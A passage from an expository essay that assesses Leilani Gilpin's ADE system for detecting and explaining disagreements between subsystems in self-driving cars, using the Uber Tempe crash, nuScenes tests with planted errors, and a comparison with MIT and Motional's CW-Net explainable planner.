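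Some of the difference is a matter of scope. Gilpin wanted to know why the software did not avoid Herzberg, while the investigators also asked why nobody made up for the software's limits. But the two accounts differ about the software as well. These are some of the entries in the timeline that the NTSB compiled from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
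| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | In the car's path |

The timeline attributes the changing labels to the LiDAR, so it does not show the camera's labels changing while the LiDAR's stayed the same. The software tracked Herzberg until the impact, but it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Without them, it often treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

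If ADE had received these classifications, its LiDAR monitor would probably have rated them as unreasonable as the vision labels. "Standing still" is also enough for the threat rule to clear an object, so the rule could have dismissed Herzberg each time her label changed. But Gilpin's LiDAR interpreter describes an object's size and movement without needing to identify it. If it could have followed Herzberg reliably in the raw data, a change of label would not have erased the record of her movement. Uber made a similar repair after the crash, and its software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. Gilpin's approach therefore addresses a real fault in the software, though not the one she diagnosed.

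To change how the car braked, a warning from ADE would have needed authority to override Uber's limits on emergency braking. When Uber's software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would still brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, and by then it was too late for that.

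The NTSB's best example of the problem that interested Gilpin involves the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Nothing in the car could have resolved such a conflict. After the crash, Uber and Volvo changed the radar frequency and agreed which system would have priority in which circumstances.

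The report also casts doubt on ADE's advice, because it indicates that for most of the approach the car was not going too fast to stop. According to the braking tests, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

The advice to "veer" is also incomplete because it gives no direction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, that maneuver was no longer possible.

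### What a reconstruction can prove

Gilpin knew how the crash had ended, and she created much of the disagreement between the subsystems herself. She entered the vision system's changing labels as part of the setup. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian with a bicycle, so she also added noise to the LiDAR data and extended the detection to the length of a bicycle. The added length affects the outcome because the threat rule requires a large object. In one of Gilpin's nuScenes examples, the LiDAR interpreter describes a pedestrian as "small", and the rule would not treat a pedestrian described that way as a threat at any distance.

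She set out to check that ADE detected the inconsistency and could explain why it was critical, and she wanted the explanation to resemble the account in the accident report. Resemblance is weak evidence because that account had guided the choice of inputs. ADE analysed the log afterwards and never steered the simulated car, so the test does not show whether veering and slowing would have saved Herzberg.

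The run shows that ADE can detect a conflict between unclear vision output and a clear LiDAR reading, make a sensible choice between them and print its reasons. The run cannot show how often the same rules would raise a false alarm on an uneventful drive, which matters because Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Volvo's reconstruction, which the NTSB describes, also began from a known outcome, but it simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle to see what Volvo's own emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they indicate whether the car would have hit her and how much that depends on details nobody knows exactly. Gilpin could have varied the object's size, distance and speed in the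 same way to find where ADE's verdict changes.

### Explanations that someone can challenge

When monitors disagree, the synthesizer builds an argument tree of the reasons it must test for each goal. A user can query the tree to see what supports a conclusion. In the Tempe case, the conclusion that the object is a threat is supported by its size, movement and nearness, and by the LiDAR monitor's classification of the reading as reasonable.

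Users can also ask counterfactual questions about what would have changed the conclusion. Gilpin gives the example of someone refused a loan, who may want to know that earning $1,000 more a month would have been enough to get it. For the Tempe object, removing any one of the three properties would have cleared it. Users can add or withdraw facts and see whether the conclusion still holds, much as AMORD withdraws whatever depended on a false assumption. The thesis describes these queries but shows none for the crash.

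Gilpin had courts in mind as well as engineers. When a person is accused of causing harm, a court can hear and test their explanation. Machines cannot yet provide this kind of evidence without substantial effort, and Gilpin notes that finding the root cause of the Uber crash took several weeks. In a poster on ADE, Gilpin lists legal and liability analysis among the architecture's uses.

A fixed paragraph of explanation is of limited use in an adversarial proceeding, because the opposing lawyer cannot find out what it depends on and so cannot easily try to discredit it. With an argument tree, Herzberg's family could have asked what the car would have done if she had not been pushing a bicycle. If they had learned that the rule might have led the car to disregard her because she was too small, they would have had powerful evidence against whoever wrote the rule.

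Gilpin's hope that such explanations will give "an unbiased account of what happened and why" is too optimistic, because the manufacturer would choose the rules and the priorities. The tree could accurately record how the car applied a bad rule without showing that the rule was bad.

It also can't answer every counterfactual a court might raise. Gilpin asks whether the car would have detected Herzberg with more certainty in daylight, or if she had walked more slowly. Neither lighting nor walking speed appears in the safety tree, so answering these questions would require simulating the car and its sensors.

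A court may well need such evidence, because US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. The Tempe investigation also shows why the raw data must remain available alongside any explanation. The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. A car's explanation would likewise need to be checked against the car's logs, particularly if the manufacturer were the defendant.

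## Tests on driving data with planted errors, in 2020 and after

The Tempe simulation was a single case, so Gilpin also tested ADE on thousands of recorded objects. She needed driving data with errors, but the public data sets have hardly any because people curate them by hand and the recorded driving is smooth. So she planted errors in the labels and boxes of nuScenes. She expected the synthesizer to detect them more reliably than the monitors could alone, and to explain which subsystem had failed and why.

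### How the test worked

nuScenes contains 1,000 short clips, each made up of snapshots. Gilpin planted errors only in individual snapshots. An error lasting several snapshots would have required tracking objects over time, which she considered outside the thesis's scope.

Whenever the program loaded a snapshot, it randomly chose about half the objects to alter. It either swapped an object's label for another, keeping the overall mix of labels the same, or changed the object's size by a random amount between 0 and 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of object size in metres. Gilpin wanted plausible errors, because a car 20 metres wide would be too easy to catch.

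The choice of range affects the results. Because the range starts at zero, some scrambled objects hardly change, yet accepting them counts as a miss for ADE. The range also has no negative values, so as Gilpin describes it, objects can grow but never shrink. The test therefore doesn't cover a sensor that detects only part of a lorry.

Gilpin ran the test ten times on the 18,538 annotations in the small version of nuScenes and averaged the results for three settings. With no synthesizer, ADE reports every error any monitor raises. With a single preferred subsystem, the synthesizer always relies on the same one, which Gilpin picked arbitrarily. With safety first, the synthesizer uses the passenger-safety goal and is more likely to classify threatening objects as errors.

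| Setting | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Single preferred subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so its false alarms and misses are shares of all objects. About half the objects were intact and the rest were scrambled, so the error rates within each group are about double the table's figures. With safety first, ADE wrongly flagged about 9.6% of intact objects and missed about 3.4% of scrambled ones. With no synthesizer, it wrongly flagged about 14.2% and missed about 14.6%.

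In a poster on ADE, Gilpin reported that the synthesizer reduced both false positives and false negatives. That is true of the safety setting, but always preferring one subsystem more than halved the false negatives while slightly increasing the false positives, which Gilpin mainly wanted to reduce.

### An improvement without a clear cause

The differences are too large to be an accident of the random scrambling, but their cause is unclear. Misses fell by more than three-quarters with the synthesizer. Yet if the setting with no synthesizer reports every error the monitors find, a synthesizer that only chooses among those reports should miss at least as many. The figures also imply that ADE flagged about 49.8% of objects with no synthesizer and 53.1% with safety first, so the synthesizer apparently flagged objects that no monitor had reported.

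The threat rule alone cannot explain this. Flagging more objects because they are moving, near and large should have added false alarms, since those properties are no evidence that a label is wrong, but false alarms went down. Gilpin may have scored the settings differently, for instance by counting an error as detected only if ADE traced it to the right subsystem, but she does not say so in the thesis.

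She prints ADE's output for two objects from a snapshot containing 69, before and after scrambling:

| Object and position | With the true label | With a scrambled label |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at (373.256, 1130.419, 0.8) | Right size, somewhat close, to the right | As a traffic cone: too tall, no commonsense support |
| Car at (353.794, 1132.355, 0.602) | Right size, somewhat close, to the right | As an adult pedestrian: too wide, too deep, too far from a street |

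With the true labels, ADE judged all 69 objects reasonable. At a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, it should have wrongly flagged six or seven of them. The difference is possibly because a scrambled object makes ADE more likely to flag the objects near it. Both explanations of scrambled objects end with "Ignoring objects detected to the right." Gilpin also expected false alarms to approach zero if she planted much larger size errors, which makes little sense if ADE judges each intact object separately. If scrambled objects do affect how ADE judges their neighbours, it would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary driving than the table suggests. Running ADE on the unaltered annotations would show whether it does.

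The line about ignoring objects is a more serious problem. The "traffic cone" is a pedestrian, and ADE correctly flagged it as too tall to be a cone. Taken literally, though, the output would have the car disregard the pedestrian and everything else on that side, including a car almost 20 metres from the pedestrian. In the Tempe simulation, the synthesizer discounted the inconsistent vision labels but kept the LiDAR's detection of something large and moving. Here too it should discount the label but keep the box, which is still good evidence that something the height of a person is standing there.

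The scoring also does not account for consequences, although ADE's priorities are meant to identify which errors matter. A wrong label on a distant parked car counts as much as one on a pedestrian in the road. Gilpin calls the planted mistakes failures, but she acknowledges in a footnote that they have no consequences, which makes them errors by the thesis's definitions.

### Real errors and outside detectors

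Vision and LiDAR were not independent in this test because the label and the box came from the same human annotation. They agreed perfectly until Gilpin altered one of them. In a real car, both sensors make mistakes, sometimes about the same object, which leaves ADE with less information for detecting the error.

All three settings are versions of ADE, and Gilpin did not compare them with any outside detector. A simple program that checked whether each box was a normal size for its label would have been a useful comparison, because the objections ADE prints are mostly about size. Without that comparison, the tests don't show how much the commonsense database and the synthesizer add beyond a table of typical dimensions.

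Gilpin looked for real errors to test on. nuScenes runs public contests for object-detection software, and she hoped to examine the mistakes of the best entries. But the test data were private, and most of the leading programs were not open source. The available ones would have needed substantial changes because most had been trained on an older data set called KITTI. Existing collections of anomalies did not help, because each contains the output of only one subsystem.

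An advantage of planted errors is that the experimenter knows which part is wrong. Otherwise, to attribute a crash to one module, a tester needs a reliable way to tell that this module malfunctioned while the others worked. *MoDitector* (2025), a study of how to test individual modules of driving software, identifies the lack of such a method as a main challenge.

Other researchers have found errors without planting them in the data. Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, used a program called FusED to find more than 150 errors in the way driver-assistance software combined its sensors. Cases like these would test ADE better than scrambled labels, because the software produced the disagreement itself. ADE could also be compared with newer detectors, such as the one Bonnier describes in *Error Detection for Multimodal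 Classification*, which learns patterns of failure from validation data and estimates the probability that a model combining several kinds of input will be wrong. ADE gives reasons for its verdict but no probability, so an engineer cannot simply adjust a threshold to trade false alarms against misses.

Gilpin, Vishnu Penubarthi and Kagal presented ADE to data scientists in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). The conference paper keeps the thesis's synthesizer and priority hierarchy and reports tests on driving scenarios and data. It leaves other evaluations of errors to future work. By then Gilpin had worked at Sony AI and was moving to the University of California, Santa Cruz.

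Her next projects dealt with the shortage of test cases. In *Perception Challenge* (2021), Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer pointed out that failure data are unavailable and that collecting them by driving into bad situations would be unethical. They also objected that existing competitions reward completing a route more than driving safely. In a talk, *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Gilpin proposed using explanations to test a car before deployment as well as to analyse its failures afterwards.

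Some failures involve no wrong label. A car could label every cone and barrier correctly and still drive into a closed road, and the nuScenes test would not reveal the problem.

### Gilpin's own standards for explanations

The nuScenes test measured how well ADE detected errors. Gilpin had also predicted that ADE would explain which subsystem failed and why, but she supports this only with printed examples. Chapter 8 of the thesis reviews explainable AI and contains several standards she could have applied.

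Gilpin judges an explanation by whether it is interpretable, meaning that people can understand it, and complete, meaning that it describes the system's operation accurately. A more complete explanation lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two qualities are hard to combine. A list of everything a neural network computes would be perfectly complete but too long for people to understand. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture.

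The chapter describes four ways to evaluate explanations:

- compare a simplified model with the original it is meant to explain;
- check the explanation on a substitute task, such as whether the image regions it marks as important are the ones that change the output when covered;
- test whether it exposes a model with a known bias;
- ask people to judge it, or to use it to predict what the model will do.

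Gilpin is wary of relying on people's opinions, because people favour simple descriptions and researchers may end up building persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. She considers it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description in order to increase trust. Her concern about opinions also applies to her earlier survey, which asked people how convincing they found the monitors' explanations.

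ADE's explanations are fairly complete as explanations of ADE itself. They give the symbolic reasons the synthesizer uses, although they do not show where advice such as "veer" comes from. They are much less complete as explanations of the car, because they do not cover how its neural networks reached their outputs. Gilpin did not test whether someone who reads them can predict what ADE or the car will do next.

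Gilpin proposed better tests, in which people could not finish a task without good explanations. In one, a person and a computer would discuss a software bug until they found its cause. Another was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must share information in a restricted language. Such tasks would penalise a convincing but false explanation, because it would lead the team to the wrong answer.

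### Cars with fewer separate parts

One limitation of ADE is that it needs a machine with separate parts. An engineer has to know how the machine is divided and build a monitor for each part. The parts must also report on overlapping matters, or the synthesizer can only summarise what each one reports. A person also has to set the priorities. Gilpin thought this was straightforward as long as the passenger came first, but she noted that considering people outside the car as well would lead to the trolley problem, the philosophical dilemma about whom to save when someone must be harmed. She hoped later versions could learn priorities from passengers' feedback.

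ADE's need for separate parts has become more restrictive as cars have changed. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) describe a shift from modular software, with separate programs for perception, planning and control, to a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers can trace errors more easily in modular software, but errors accumulate as they pass from one module to the next. A single network avoids this and can be optimised as a whole for driving, but it is harder to explain. ADE could still check the network's final commands against LiDAR or a rulebook, but it would have no separate vision output to check. Some newer designs keep distinct modules and train them together, which would give ADE more outputs to check.

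Some driving models now explain their own decisions. According to NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), its Alpamayo 1.5 model takes in sensor data and text and outputs both a planned path and written reasoning. NVIDIA presents this as an aid to safety auditing. Gilpin's monitor, by contrast, uses hand-written rules and a database separate from the system it checks. According to Chapter 8, a system that explains its own decisions can give a reasonable description of a decision it made for unreasonable reasons. Alpamayo's written reasoning would therefore need testing, for instance by changing the scene and seeing whether the path and the stated reason change together.

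Gilpin's later publications include a study of whether large language models can explain themselves. Her work on "accountability layers" continues the thesis's approach of explaining a complex system's failures in terms of its parts.

### CW-Net: can people predict the car?

Researchers with access to a network's internals can build the explanation into its decisions. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a joint project of MIT and the driverless-car company Motional. They described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) and published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in September 2026.

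The original planning network proposes several paths for the car. It converts each path i, together with the surrounding scene, into a list of numbers zᵢ, and a final layer scores the path by how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with a concept classifier C and a new scoring layer R′, so that the score becomes

rᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

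The classifier turns the numbers into probabilities for concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ receives only those probabilities, so the concepts shown on the dashboard are part of the decision. Kenny and colleagues trained the new layers to recognise labelled situations and to choose the same paths as the original planner, without changing the rest of the network. In simulation, the driving scores changed by less than 1%.

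This arrangement makes the explanation faithful to the planner, but the planner may represent the road incorrectly. In the 2024 version, the concepts' average accuracy was 54% and their precision was 23%, so fewer than a quarter of the positive classifications matched the labels. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes. Even so, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes concept classification errors in the *Nature* paper's supplementary results.

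Motional's test drives show that a faithful report of a mistake can be useful. One car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net indicated "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. On another occasion, the driver blamed a passenger pick-up zone for a stop, while CW-Net indicated nearby vehicles. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars, it started driving again.

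In a third test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and started the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists and was choosing paths that would have hit them. A rule-based backup system had been stopping the car. The low probability alone could not prove this, since the classifier might have missed the cyclist, but it gave the driver a reason to doubt a planner that seemed to work.

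This is the kind of conflict between subsystems that Gilpin designed ADE to find. The perception system detected the cyclist, but the planner did not take it into account, and the backup system overrode the planner. CW-Net displayed information only from the planner, so the driver had to notice the mismatch. A synthesizer with access to all three subsystems might have reported it immediately. CW-Net needs access to the planner's internals, but it can show why the planner chose a path, which Gilpin's external monitors cannot.

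Tomov (2026) acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps. That planner may therefore have had more faults for CW-Net to reveal than a finished product would.

Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations on people who were not in the car. For the 2024 version, 120 people followed reconstructions of the three incidents online and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations gave an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. The difference is large, but rejecting a wrong guess is easier than predicting what a car will do.

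The *Nature* version tested prediction directly, which brings it close to Gilpin's standard of completeness. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. Another, with 99 participants, used recordings of a person driving the car on public roads and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the explanations improved predictions, including during surprising events.

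They have not shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown reports that the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept for one type of planner and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. The driver in the cyclist test had repeated runs in which to notice that one probability was too low.
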